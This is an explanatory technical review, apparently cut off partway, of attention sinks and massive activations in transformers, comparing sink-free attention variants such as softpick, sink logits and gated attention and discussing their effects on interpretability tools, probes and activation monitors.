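# Do sink-free attention variants make transformers easier to interpret and monitor?

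## Attention sinks, massive activations and the tools used to read models

Transformers are the neural networks behind most current language models. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represent each token as a long vector of numbers, and update those vectors layer by layer until the last layer predicts the next token. An operation called attention moves information between tokens, and in most trained transformers a large share of that attention goes to one uninformative token, usually the first in the text. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). The vectors for these tokens usually also contain a few enormous numbers, called massive activations. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of attention sinks.

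Sinks matter to anyone who interprets or monitors a model through its internals, because the available tools take attention weights and activations as input. Some newer attention designs largely remove sinks. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), for example, reports no sinks in models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Whether such designs also make a model easier to interpret and monitor depends on what sinks and massive activations are, and on how each affects the tools.

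### Attention and the sum-to-one rule

A transformer keeps a running sum of vectors at each position, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to this sum. In each layer, the attention block moves information between positions, and then the feed-forward block (also called the MLP) transforms each position on its own. The attention block has several heads that run in parallel, each with its own trained weights. A head computes three shorter vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. Multiplying the current position's query with another position's key gives a score for how relevant that other position is. The value is what the current position receives from the other position.

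The softmax function turns these scores into weights. For a current position i and a position j that it can see, the weight is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The sum runs over all positions m up to and including i, since language models block attention to later tokens, a rule called the causal mask. The head's output is the weighted average Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. The denominator adds up all the numerators, so the weights always sum to one, and no choice of queries and keys can make the total smaller.

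Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant. Suppose a head copies people's names, and the text is a start marker followed by "The cat sat", which contains no names. Let the scaled scores at "sat" be 6 for the start marker and 0 for each of the three words. Since exp(6) is about 403 and exp(0) is 1, the marker gets a weight of 403/406, or 0.993, and each word gets about 0.0025. Let the value vectors, cut to two numbers for brevity, be (0.02, −0.01) for the marker and (1.0, 2.0), (−1.5, 0.5) and (0.8, −1.2) for the words. The output is then about (0.021, −0.007). If the head had spread its weight evenly over the three words, it would have added (0.10, 0.43) to the residual stream, a vector about twenty times longer and irrelevant to copying names. Adding almost nothing at a given position is called a no-op. The attention sink makes this possible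 because the start marker takes most of the weight and has a value vector close to zero.

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, found that sink tokens in trained models have much smaller value vectors than other tokens. They also identified a head in Llama 2 7B that is active on GitHub code but dormant on Wikipedia text, where it puts its attention weight on the sink. But the no-op account does not cover every case. Some sinks have a value vector of ordinary size, and attending to them adds the same vector at many positions.

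The simplest measure of an attention sink is sink mass, the average share of attention that goes to the sink token. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) reports a sink mass of 0.563 in the small version of GPT-2, averaged over the middle and later layers. Many papers instead report the percentage of heads that are sink heads, often called the sink ratio. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counts a head as a sink head if its average weight on the first token exceeds 0.3. It found a ratio of 99% in Llama 3 8B, and 91% with random tokens as input, so the meaning of the text can hardly be the cause. The two measures can diverge. If a head's average weight on the first token falls from 0.9 to 0.35, it loses most of its sink mass but still counts fully towards the ratio.

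### Massive activations and outlier features

An activation is a single number in the residual stream, at one token and in one dimension. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, the largest had a magnitude of 2,622, while the median was 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 values in a hidden state were massive. They appeared only in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

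These values barely vary with the input, yet the model depends on them. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four values to zero at one layer, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) went to infinity, and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their averages instead caused no measurable change. The values therefore have to be present but carry no information about the text, which is why the researchers compare them to the constant bias term in a linear equation.

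Outlier features resemble massive activations, but an outlier feature is a whole dimension that is unusually large across many tokens, whereas a massive activation is one value at one token. Using a standard test for outlier features (magnitude above 6 at a sizeable fraction of layers and tokens, in nearly all texts), Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 such dimensions in Llama 2 7B and 25 in the 13B model, none of which held massive activations. Some later papers blur the distinction by tracing massive activations back to the 2022 work on outlier features. The distinction matters here because a design that removes one may not remove the other.

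### How a sink forms

In Llama-type models several groups have traced the same chain of events, and it starts with the causal mask. The first token has nothing before it, so every head gives it a weight of one on itself and returns its own value vector unmixed. Later tokens receive averages, and averaging cancels whatever the value vectors do not share. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, model this with value vectors of length one that all have cosine similarity α with a common direction. The expected squared length of a head's output is then

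α² + (1 − α²) Σⱼ pⱼ²

where the pⱼ are the attention weights. For the first token the sum of squares is 1. For a token that attends evenly to 64 positions it is 1/64. Their measurements in Llama 3.1 8B point the same way: the output of the first attention block shrinks from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 sixty-four tokens later.

Interventions suggest that a token can become a sink because attention doesn't mix in information from other tokens. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made a token in the middle of a text attend only to itself, and it became a new sink. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) did the same to the sixteenth token in five models. The share of heads with a sink at that position rose from almost zero to 74% in Llama 3.2 3B and 51% in Qwen2 7B, but only to 15% in Mistral 7B. They also built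 texts from a single repeated token, where mixing has no effect because all the value vectors are the same. In Llama 3.2 3B, massive activations then appeared at every position.

Mistral also fits the account poorly in another experiment. When Peng and colleagues removed the start marker from the input, Mistral's sink ratio dropped from 87% to 2%, while Llama 3.1 8B's dropped from 94% to 89%. They attribute Mistral's drop to training with a sliding attention window, which leaves the first token outside the window and makes the model rely on the marker itself.

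Next, an early feed-forward block amplifies the difference. In Llama 2 7B, this block is in the second layer. It multiplies two linear projections of its input together, so its response grows with the square of the input. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) shows that the output in the affected dimensions is roughly λ(s·h)², where h is the input, s is a particular direction and λ is very large. These dimensions share nearly the same s, which explains why they spike together and in fixed proportions. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the vocabulary triggers the spike when placed first. Li and colleagues found a single neuron in Llama 2 7B that fires for the first token and writes into a handful of dimensions, including dimension 2533, which Sun, Chen and colleagues had identified two years earlier.

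Studies differ on whether the spike always arises in a single layer. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that it does in every model family they examined, and that the feed-forward weights and the normalization step just before them together produce the massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found one or two such blocks, depending on the model. When they trained models with a purely linear feed-forward block, or with none, large values still built up, but gradually over several layers. The single-step spike therefore seems to be the efficient way to produce massive activations, but not the only way.

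The huge value stays in the stream until a block near the end of the network cancels it by writing the same value with the opposite sign. The blocks in between add contributions two to three orders of magnitude smaller. Each of them reads the stream through a normalization step, which divides a vector by its length and multiplies it by the square root of its dimension. Suppose a token in a stream of 4,096 dimensions has entries of about 0.2. Normalization turns them into entries of about 1. If two of the entries are instead 2,600 and 1,500, those two become roughly 55 and 32, and all the others become about 0.004. The entries that distinguished this token from others are now close to zero, and the spikes keep the same proportions from text to text, so the heads receive nearly the same vector every time.

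A constant input gives a constant key, and heads can learn to align their queries with it. Gu and colleagues showed that in Llama 3 8B the sink's key has a smaller norm than other keys, but receives high attention because the angle between it and the queries is small. Only some heads align their queries this way, which is why the same layer can contain both sink heads and ordinary heads. Shi and colleagues observed that sinks begin in the layer right after massive activations emerge, which is consistent with the massive activations producing the sinks.

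The same result occurs in GPT-2 through a different mechanism. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the input, and a learned constant (a bias) to each query. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that the first feed-forward block turns the vector for position one into a massive activation, which the key weights then align with the query bias. Setting the query biases to zero cut sink mass from 0.563 to 0.251. Replacing the first position's vector with the second's cut it to 0.017, while erasing the identity of the first token left it almost unchanged at 0.561. Architectures without query biases or without learned position vectors also have sinks. The researchers conclude that there is no universal sink circuit, and that if a designer removes one component, a model may rebuild a sink from others. The first conclusion seems well supported, but they inferred the second from a small model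 (124 million parameters) and did not train a modified model to test it.

### Sinks and massive activations can come apart

The chain suggests that massive activations make sinks possible. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this by training Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, and changing one design choice at a time. The standard design normalizes the input of each block but leaves its output unbounded. One alternative, sandwich normalization, also normalizes the output before it joins the residual stream. A variant of sandwich normalization applies input normalization only to queries and keys. Another alternative, DynamicTanh, replaces normalization with a function that squashes each number separately, so it cannot turn a spike into a constant vector. In a different experiment, they kept the standard design and computed the training loss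 only at late positions in the text.

| Training set-up | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalization | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, input normalization for queries and keys only | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Standard, loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

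Sinks and massive activations can change independently. Three changes to normalization shrank the largest activation by a factor of 7 to 40 but left sinks common. The change to the training loss made activations ten times larger, while most sink heads disappeared. Sinks in standard models thus usually form through the chain described above, but they can form without it. An activation of 520 is much reduced, but it may still count as massive under the 2024 definition. The sink ratio also counts only heads above a threshold, so sink mass could have shifted without changing the ratio.

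This result makes it harder to tell why an interpretability tool might work better on a sink-free model. Many sink-free variants reduce both sinks and massive activations, so the improvement may come from either change. The tool might have improved as much on a model with sandwich normalization that still had its sinks.

### The instruments

A circuit is a small set of a model's parts (heads, neurons, feed-forward blocks) that together carry out one identifiable task. Researchers establish a circuit through interventions, in which they remove or transplant a part and check whether the behaviour disappears or moves with it, as in the GPT-2 study above. They often get their first hint of which heads to examine from attention maps, but a map with most of its weight on the first token is little help in choosing them.

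A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained on another network's activations. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each feature corresponds to something meaningful. SAEs are usually scored by variance explained, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Massive activations directly affect this score. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that they can place up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1).

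A probe is a small classifier, often one linear layer, that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a label, such as whether a request is harmful. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. An activation monitor is a probe or similar detector that runs during deployment and raises a flag when its score crosses a threshold. It has to work on inputs unlike its training data and raise few enough false alarms that someone will review them.

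Quantization stores weights or activations in fewer bits, which rounds them to a coarse grid. An 8-bit grid covering −2,600 to 2,600 has steps of about 20, so a typical activation of 0.2 rounds to zero. If each token gets its own grid, a massive activation reduces precision only for the token that carries it, but an outlier feature still widens the steps for every token where it is large.

Whether sink-free variants make transformers easier to interpret and monitor therefore involves several questions. For circuits, the question is whether attention maps and interventions identify the components responsible for a behavior more clearly once heads no longer attend to a sink. For features, it is whether SAEs recover more meaningful or more repeatable directions when PC1 no longer dominates, which has more to do with massive activations than with sinks. For probes, it is whether training and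 stability improve, since a linear classifier may learn to ignore two huge constant dimensions on its own. A monitor on a quantized model faces rounding error, to which outlier features may contribute as much as massive activations do. The last question is how much the variants reduce capability or make training harder, since a clearer model would help little if few developers were willing to build it.

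## How the sink-free variants work

In standard attention, the easiest way for a head to add almost nothing is to attend to a sink. Sink-free variants give heads another way to do this, so training is less likely to produce a sink. Su and colleagues sort the variants into gates, modified softmax functions and learnable attention biases. These categories overlap. For example, the bias that OpenAI uses in its open-weight models is mathematically a gate.

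Throughout, sⱼ stands for the scaled score qᵢ·kⱼ/√d that one head gives to position j from the current position i.

### Adding a term to the softmax denominator

Evan Miller proposed the smallest change in a 2023 blog post, *Attention Is Off by One*. It adds one to the denominator:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (1 + Σₘ exp(sₘ))

The weights on real tokens can now sum to less than one. Ordinary softmax would give the same result if the text had an extra position with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026) calls this extra position the phantom. Suppose a head gives four tokens a score of −3 each. Standard softmax gives each token a weight of 0.25, no matter how low their shared score is. With the 1 added to the denominator, each token gets about 0.04, and the head's output is about a sixth as large.

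The change works only if the head can push its scores low enough, which gets harder as the text grows. For the weights on real tokens to sum to 0.1, each score must be about −3.6 if there are four equally irrelevant tokens and about −9.1 if there are a thousand.

*Softpick* (Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji, 2025) compared this variant with several others in matched models of 340 million parameters. The models trained for only 10,000 steps, but sinks still formed under standard softmax. Adding one to the denominator cut the sink ratio (at the usual threshold of 0.3) from 34.9% to 16.4% and the largest activation magnitude from 271 to 84.

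OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned version, in which each head has its own trained number b, the sink logit:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₘ exp(sₘ))

Setting b to 0 gives Miller's formula, and a larger b makes it easier for the head to give the tokens little attention. The design adds almost no parameters. The larger model has 36 layers with 64 heads each, so it needs 2,304 values of b among its 117 billion parameters. OpenAI explains that the term lets a head attend to no token at all, but the model card contains no measurements of sinks.

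Wang measured the effect in models of 10 to 350 million parameters that differed, at each size, only in their attention mechanism. In the standard model with 124 million parameters, the first token received 6.0% of the attention, and its value vector was 0.42 times as long as those of later tokens. With a sink logit, the first token received 0.5% of the attention on real tokens, and its value vector had an ordinary length. At 350 million parameters, the sink logit reduced the first token's share from 11% to 0.7%.

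The phantom received 31% of all attention in the 124-million-parameter model and 53% in the 350-million one, several times more than the sinks it replaced. Some of that attention probably came from many weak sinks. In the standard 124-million model, 36% of attention went to the quarter of tokens with the shortest value vectors, and adding the sink logit reduced this to 20%. Wang also found that the phantom received 34% to 48% of attention in gpt-oss-20b, a production model.

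Zuhri and colleagues found that adding a sink logit removed sinks less completely. In their short runs, 8.8% of heads still had a sink on the first token. Those heads alone bring the average attention weight on that token to at least 2.6%, compared with 0.7% in Wang's model of similar size. The strength of the effect seems to depend on the training recipe, which differed between the two studies.

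Register tokens, which are extra tokens without content, leave softmax unchanged and instead give the sink its own place.

### Why a sink logit is a gate

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, prove that a sink logit has exactly the same effect as multiplying the ordinary attention weights by a gate. Let Z = Σₘ exp(sₘ) be the ordinary softmax denominator, and let lse(s) = log Z. The ordinary weight is aⱼ = exp(sⱼ)/Z. The weight with a sink logit is then

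ãⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (Z + exp(b))
= aⱼ · Z / (Z + exp(b))
= aⱼ · 1 / (1 + exp(b − lse(s)))
= aⱼ · sigmoid(lse(s) − b)

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If lse(s) = 2 and b = 4, the gate is sigmoid(−2), or about 0.12, so the head writes only 12% of its ordinary output. Now suppose the text also contains a token with a score of 6. This raises lse(s) to about 6.02 and the gate to 0.88, and the head writes most of its output.

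The gate multiplies every token's weight by the same factor, so it leaves their relative weights unchanged. It depends only on the scores, and it can open as far when many tokens match the query poorly as when one token matches it well. For example, a thousand tokens that all score 0 give lse(s) = 6.9, and with b = 4 the gate is 0.95.

This limits what a sink logit can do in very long texts. Multiplying a head's attention weights by a common factor can shrink its output when nothing in the context is relevant, but it can't raise the weight of one relevant document relative to thousands of distractors. Gollapudi and colleagues added a sink logit to each layer of a model that searches for a relevant document among thousands in its context. With 10,000 documents, the share of queries answered correctly rose only from 0.2% to 2.5% on one search benchmark.

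### Weights that can reach zero

Ordinary softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) argues that this is why massive activations grow. To add nothing, a head needs weights close to zero on every token with a substantial value vector, which requires a large gap between the attention scores. Normalization limits how far apart the scores can be, so the feed-forward block in the previous layer has to write very large activations to widen the gap. Because the weights never reach zero, the gradient keeps pushing these activations up throughout training.

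Their clipped softmax stretches the weights slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and cuts off the excess:

aⱼ = clip((ζ − γ) · softmax(s)ⱼ + γ, 0, 1), with ζ ≥ 1 and γ ≤ 0

With ζ = 1 and γ = −0.03, every weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero and passes back no gradient. In BERT-base, a 2018 language model with 109 million parameters, this setting cut the largest activation from 735 to 20 and slightly improved perplexity. With γ = −0.003, the largest activation was still 688. Stretching only the upper end (ζ = 1.03, γ = 0), which lets weights reach exactly one, left it at 741. The benefit therefore came from the exact zeros.

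The smaller γ may have failed because the training texts were short. They had at most 128 tokens, so a head that spreads its attention evenly over a full text gives each token a weight of about 0.008. Clipping at 0.029 sets all of these weights to zero, so the head adds nothing and needs no sink, while clipping at 0.003 leaves them above zero. By the same arithmetic, a fixed γ would remove more and more useful attention as texts get longer.

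Other designs drop the normalization. Sigmoid attention gives each token the weight sigmoid(sⱼ), whatever the other scores are. ReLU attention uses max(0, sⱼ), usually divided by the length of the text. In both, a head can add almost nothing by giving every token a low score. But the total weight can also grow large, because the weights don't have to sum to 1. Under sigmoid attention, a thousand tokens with a score of 0 would each get a weight of 0.5, for a total of 500, so the scores need a negative offset in long texts.

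In 2024, Gu and colleagues found that sinks weaken when attention weights are no longer normalized and return when normalization is restored. This is good evidence that the sum-to-one rule, rather than the exponential function in softmax, causes sinks. In short runs by Zuhri and colleagues, a variant they call ReLU softmax had sinks in 4.6% of heads and a largest activation of 61.

Their own proposal, softpick, allows exact zeros and also breaks the sum-to-one rule:

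aⱼ = max(0, exp(sⱼ) − 1) / Σₘ |exp(sₘ) − 1|

A token with a negative score gets no weight but still adds to the denominator. For scores of 2, −1 and −3, the terms exp(s) − 1 are 6.39, −0.63 and −0.95, so the weights are 0.80, 0 and 0. If all the scores are negative, all the weights are zero.

Zuhri and colleagues also tried a simpler function that leaves negative scores out of the denominator. In the same example, the first token would get a weight of 1, because the weights sum to one whenever any score is positive. This version still had sinks in 25.6% of heads, even though 61% of its attention weights were exactly zero. Its largest activation was 312, higher than under standard softmax. Producing zeros therefore isn't enough to remove sinks if a head's weights must still sum to one whenever a score is positive.

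Softpick removed sinks completely by the usual measure, the sink ratio. After full training runs, the ratio was 0% at both model sizes, compared with 63.4% for softmax at 340 million parameters and 15.0% at 1.8 billion. In the smaller model, the largest activation fell from 240 to 45, and the large activations that remained were in the last layer. More than 99% of attention weights were exactly zero in the smaller model, and about 96% in the larger one.

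The formula also has two weaknesses, which Zuhri and colleagues suspect explain softpick's poorer results at 1.8 billion parameters. One is that heads can stop learning. Negative scores are in the denominator so that they still receive a gradient, but this works only while at least one score is positive. If all the scores are negative, the output and every gradient are zero, and the head learns nothing from that position. At the end of training, 9% of heads in the smaller model and 21% in the larger one were dead, meaning that they output practically zero on at least 95% of tokens. These shares were about twice as high early in training, so longer runs might revive more heads.

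Softpick's other weakness is that, in long texts, it can impair the heads that pick out one token from many. If one relevant token has a score of 4 and a thousand others have a score of −5, softmax gives the relevant token a weight of 0.89. Softpick gives it only 0.05, because each irrelevant token adds almost 1 to the denominator.

### Gating the output of a head

A gate leaves the softmax alone and reduces the result. Bondarenko and colleagues tested an early form in 2023, in which a small linear layer in each head produced one number between 0 and 1 for each token. It added less than 0.009% to the size of BERT-base. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, by Alibaba's Qwen team and university researchers, took the idea to models with up to 15 billion parameters and compared more than 30 variants. The main design is

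y′ = y ⊙ sigmoid(xW)

where y is the head's usual output, x is the current token's normalized residual stream, W is a trained matrix, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors number by number.

The attention weights still sum to one, but the head can now discard what it has read. In the earlier example, the name-copying head would have added (0.10, 0.43) at "sat" if it had spread its weight over the three words. A gate of 0.02 reduces this to (0.002, 0.009), which is smaller than what the head added with a sink.

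The researchers tried the gate in five places. It barely changed perplexity when placed after the queries, the keys or the final output matrix, giving between 5.98 and 6.02 compared with 6.03 without a gate. Gating the values lowered perplexity to 5.82, and gating the head's output lowered it to 5.76. The researchers attribute these gains to the gate's position between the two matrices that a value passes through, one before the averaging and one after it. With only averaging between them, the two matrices act as a single low-rank linear map, and a gate makes that map nonlinear and more expressive. This explanation covers the improvement in prediction but not the effect on sinks, and a design could in principle improve one without the other.

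An ablation in the 15-billion-parameter model shows which properties of the gate affect attention sinks. The activation figures are averages of each layer's largest value, so the peak in the whole model is higher than these figures.

| Gate | Mean gate value | Attention on first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| On the output, separate for each head and dimension | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 |
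| On the output, one number per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 |
| On the output, shared across heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 |
| On the values | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 |
| On the output, the same for every token | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 |
| On the output, never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 |

The gate must be able to get close to zero to remove the sink. When the researchers restricted it to values between 0.5 and 1, the first token still received nearly as much attention as before. The no-op account predicts this, because such a gate can at most halve a head's output.

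A gate with fixed values for each head also did little, because whether a head has something to contribute changes from token to token. This also differs between heads, so a gate shared by all heads can't close for an idle head without also blocking the output of an active one, and the idle head still needs a sink. The shared gate reduced the largest activation by almost three quarters but left 30.1% of attention on the first token.

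The ablation doesn't fully separate these properties. Across the six gated models, attention on the first token always increases with the mean gate value, so a low mean might matter as much as having a separate gate for each head.

The best gated model isn't entirely free of sinks either. It gives the first token 4.8% of its attention, while a model that spread its attention evenly would give it about 0.2% if the test texts were as long as the training context of 4,096 tokens. Zuhri and colleagues also found that gating reduces sinks. In their short runs, gated attention cut the sink ratio from 34.9% to 2.0% and the largest activation from 271 to 49.

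### Gating the values

In the ablation, the gate on the values shrank the activations almost as much as the best gate did, but nearly two thirds of the attention on the first token remained. The Qwen researchers conclude that sinks don't require massive activations, which agrees with the normalization experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues.

Wang's experiments help explain why the sink stays. They include a design that Bu and colleagues proposed in 2025 as value-state gated attention. It computes a gate from each value vector:

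gⱼ = sigmoid(w·vⱼ + c)

Every position that attends to token j then receives gⱼvⱼ instead of vⱼ. The gate gⱼ depends only on token j, not on the position attending to it, so it can't pass the token's value to one position and block it from another. To add nothing at a given position, the head therefore still has to attend to a token whose gate is closed, which makes that token a sink.

In Wang's model with 124 million parameters, the sink remained with this gate. The first token received 7.1% of attention, slightly more than the 6.0% in the standard model. Its value vector had an ordinary length before the gate, and the gate, instead of a short value vector, made the sink's contribution small.

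Wang argues that value gates also filter noise out of the values, which a sink logit cannot do. To test this, Wang took the quarter of tokens with the shortest value vectors in each head and added value vectors from unrelated positions to them. Adding them at moderate strength raised the loss (the model's prediction error) by 0.110 in the standard model, 0.021 with a sink logit and 0.029 with the value gate.

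A model could do better simply by attending less to the corrupted tokens, which explains the sink logit's result. But a model with a gate that depends only on the length of the value vector gave these tokens 44% of its attention, more than the standard model's 36%, and its loss still rose by only 0.042. This is fairly direct evidence that the gate filters out corrupted values. However, stronger noise made the corrupted vectors long enough to pass the gate, and the model then did worse than the standard one.

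### What the gate does to a sink's contribution

Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, asked how gating the output affects the part of it that comes from a sink. Stack a head's outputs for all n positions of a text into a matrix Y. It is a sum with one term for each token:

Y = Σⱼ cⱼvⱼᵀ

Here cⱼ is the column of weights that all positions give to token j. Each term has rank one, so it adds a multiple of the same vector vⱼ at each position. The column has only a few large entries for most tokens, but for a sink it is large almost everywhere, so the sink's term can become a dominant direction in Y.

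Kim and colleagues look for such directions in the matrix YYᵀ/d, which records how similar the outputs at different positions are. If the value vectors were random noise with variance σ², its expected value would be

σ² Σⱼ cⱼcⱼᵀ

and the heaviest column would produce the strongest direction. Random matrix theory gives the range of eigenvalues (the strengths of the directions) that noise alone would produce. An eigenvalue above that range is a spectral spike. The assumption about the value vectors is a simplification, and it fits poorly where a sink's value vector is close to zero. It suits a broadcast sink (one whose value vector is not small) better.

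The gate then acts as a contraction. Suppose the spike is spread over positions i with strengths pᵢ, whose squares sum to one, and points in the direction u, a vector of length one. With a gate vector gᵢ at each position, the share of the spike's energy that survives is

α = Σᵢ pᵢ² ‖gᵢ ⊙ u‖²

which can never exceed one. If the spike is spread evenly, and the gate is 0.1 at nine tenths of the positions and fully open at the rest, α is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.11. The spike loses 89% of its energy and may vanish among the noise. Kim and colleagues prove exactly when it vanishes only for a simplified gate that keeps or drops whole positions.

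In a gated Qwen model with 1 billion parameters, the attention output just after the gate had a smaller share of its variance above the noise range than the output just before it, and the variance was spread over more directions. The strongest direction after the gate was also less aligned with the sink columns.

It is less clear whether the gate suppresses the sink specifically. The gate left 4.7% of the raw energy in directions closely aligned with a sink and 4.4% in weakly aligned ones, so it shrank both about equally. A difference appeared only after the researchers rescaled each dimension to the same variance, when 74% remained in the closely aligned directions and 94.5% in the others. Most of that difference disappeared when they replaced the gate vector with its average, a single number, which left 96% and 99%.

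This makes selective contraction an unlikely explanation for why gated models have so few sinks. In the Qwen ablation, a gate with one number per head reduced attention on the first token to 7.3%, almost as much as the full gate did. It seems more likely that sinks fail to form because a head that can close its gate doesn't need them. The test by Kim and colleagues isn't conclusive on this point, however, because they averaged a gate that had been trained as a vector.

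The same study contains another clue about massive activations. During training, a sink's value vector receives gradients from every position that attends to it. Chen and Yao proposed in an earlier 2026 paper that massive activations arise in response to this concentrated gradient. A gate multiplies each position's contribution in the backward pass as well as the forward pass, so a nearly closed gate blocks most of that position's gradient.

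Kim and colleagues trained models of about 410 million parameters with and without a gate. The gate reduced the gradient at the first token's value vector from 25 times the average for other tokens to 5.7 times. It also reduced attention on the first token from 8.4% to 1.3% and the largest activation from 320 to 67. These results fit the proposal, but they don't show which of the three quantities drives the others, because all three fell together.

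### The variants side by side

The figures from Zuhri and colleagues come from their short runs, where standard softmax had a sink ratio of 35% and a largest activation of 271. The numbers in the other rows come from different models and measures, so they are not comparable with these.

| Variant | What it changes | What it removes | Measured by | Added parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax plus one | Adds 1 to the denominator | About half of sinks (ratio 16%); largest activation falls to 84 | Zuhri and colleagues | None |
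| Learned sink logit | Adds exp(b) to the denominator | Most sinks on real tokens (ratio 9%); largest activation falls to 107 | Zuhri and colleagues | One per head |
| Clipped softmax | Stretches the weights and cuts them off at 0 and 1 | Massive activations (735 to 20 in BERT-base) | Bondarenko and colleagues | None |
| Sigmoid attention | Weights each token separately, without a shared denominator | Sinks weaken, but return with normalization | Gu and colleagues | None |
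| ReLU softmax | Allows weights of exactly zero | Most sinks (ratio 5%); largest activation falls to 61 | Zuhri and colleagues | None |
| Softpick | Gives negative scores no weight but counts them in the denominator | All sinks (ratio 0%); largest activation falls to 59 | Zuhri and colleagues | None |
| Gated attention | Multiplies each head's output by a gate computed from the current token | Nearly all sinks (ratio 2%); largest activation falls to 49 | Zuhri and colleagues | One matrix per layer; 201 million in the 15-billion-parameter Qwen model, or 1.6 million with one gate value per head |
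| Value-state gate | Multiplies each value vector by a gate computed from that vector | The need for a short value vector at the sink; the sink stays | Wang | One more than the length of the value vector, per head |

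## The view that sinks are artefacts to be designed out

Several of the groups that built sink-free variants regard sinks as a side effect of softmax that a better architecture would not have. Bondarenko and colleagues changed the architecture to remove the source of the outliers that most quantization methods work around. Zuhri and colleagues likewise present softpick as addressing the root cause. In their survey, Su and colleagues ask how future transformers could work without sinks, and they list harder interpretation among the drawbacks of sinks.

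Applied to interpretability, the argument starts from the rule that attention weights sum to one, which makes an idle head put its attention on a sink. On an attention map, this looks just like attention to a token that matters. The massive activations that usually come with the sink then dominate any measure based on variance. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens in a stream of 4,096 dimensions, where ordinary entries are about 0.2 and the first token has two entries of 2,600 and 1,500. Those two entries, out of about four million, make up 98% of the sum of squares, so a tool that minimizes squared error can reduce its error only slightly by fitting the rest. Researchers can correct each tool separately, but a model whose heads can abstain would need none of these corrections. Bondarenko and colleagues made this last point only about quantization, and the argument extends it to interpretability.

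Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) ran into the problem with attention maps in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, where they trained a model to control a simulated household robot with three cameras. To understand the model's failures, they plotted how much attention its action tokens gave to each cell of the camera images. The same few cells stood out in every camera and every frame, whatever was in view, and twelve cells received 31.9% of all attention to the images. The team traced this to the pretrained image encoder, where a few position embeddings, the learned vectors that encode where a cell lies, were far longer than the rest (313 for one cell, against an average of 22).

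Adding register tokens did not help at first, because the model kept using the same cells as sinks. Larchenko and colleagues therefore moved the sinks by hand during training. They copied the position embeddings of the most-attended cells into the registers and gave each of those cells the average of its neighbours' embeddings. Afterwards the attention maps highlighted the objects and the robot's grippers. The team found the new maps useful for debugging, but they did not ablate the change and have no evidence that it made the robot more successful.

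### What the designers measured

The evidence for sink-free designs in language models is mostly about engineering. When Bondarenko and colleagues rounded the weights and activations of BERT-base to 8 bits, perplexity rose from 4.5 to about 1,300 in the standard model, but only from 4.4 to 4.6 in the model with clipped softmax.

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* reports gains in training stability and on long texts. At a high learning rate, a 48-layer model diverged without the gate and trained normally with it. The researchers suggest that smaller activations in the gated model cause fewer rounding errors during training. On a long-context benchmark, gated and standard models scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens. After the researchers extended both models to 128,000 tokens, the gated one scored 58.8 at that length and the standard one 31.7. They suspect that sinks adapt poorly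 to the extension method, but say they have no rigorous explanation.

Zuhri and colleagues call softpick's attention maps more interpretable and suggest that the maps could help with attention rollout, a method that combines maps across layers. Their evidence is a set of example maps for three short texts. In one example, a softmax head attends almost only to the first token, while the softpick head with the same number outputs zero on one text and attends to a few specific tokens in the other two. But the models were trained separately, so heads with the same number need not correspond, and the example does not show how softpick changes a particular head. They also did not test whether people could identify a head's function more accurately from the cleaner maps.

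### Register tokens in vision transformers

Research on vision transformers has gone further. These models cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. Most also have a class token, whose final vector represents the whole image. Vision transformers have no causal mask, so no patch has the special position that the first token has in a language model.
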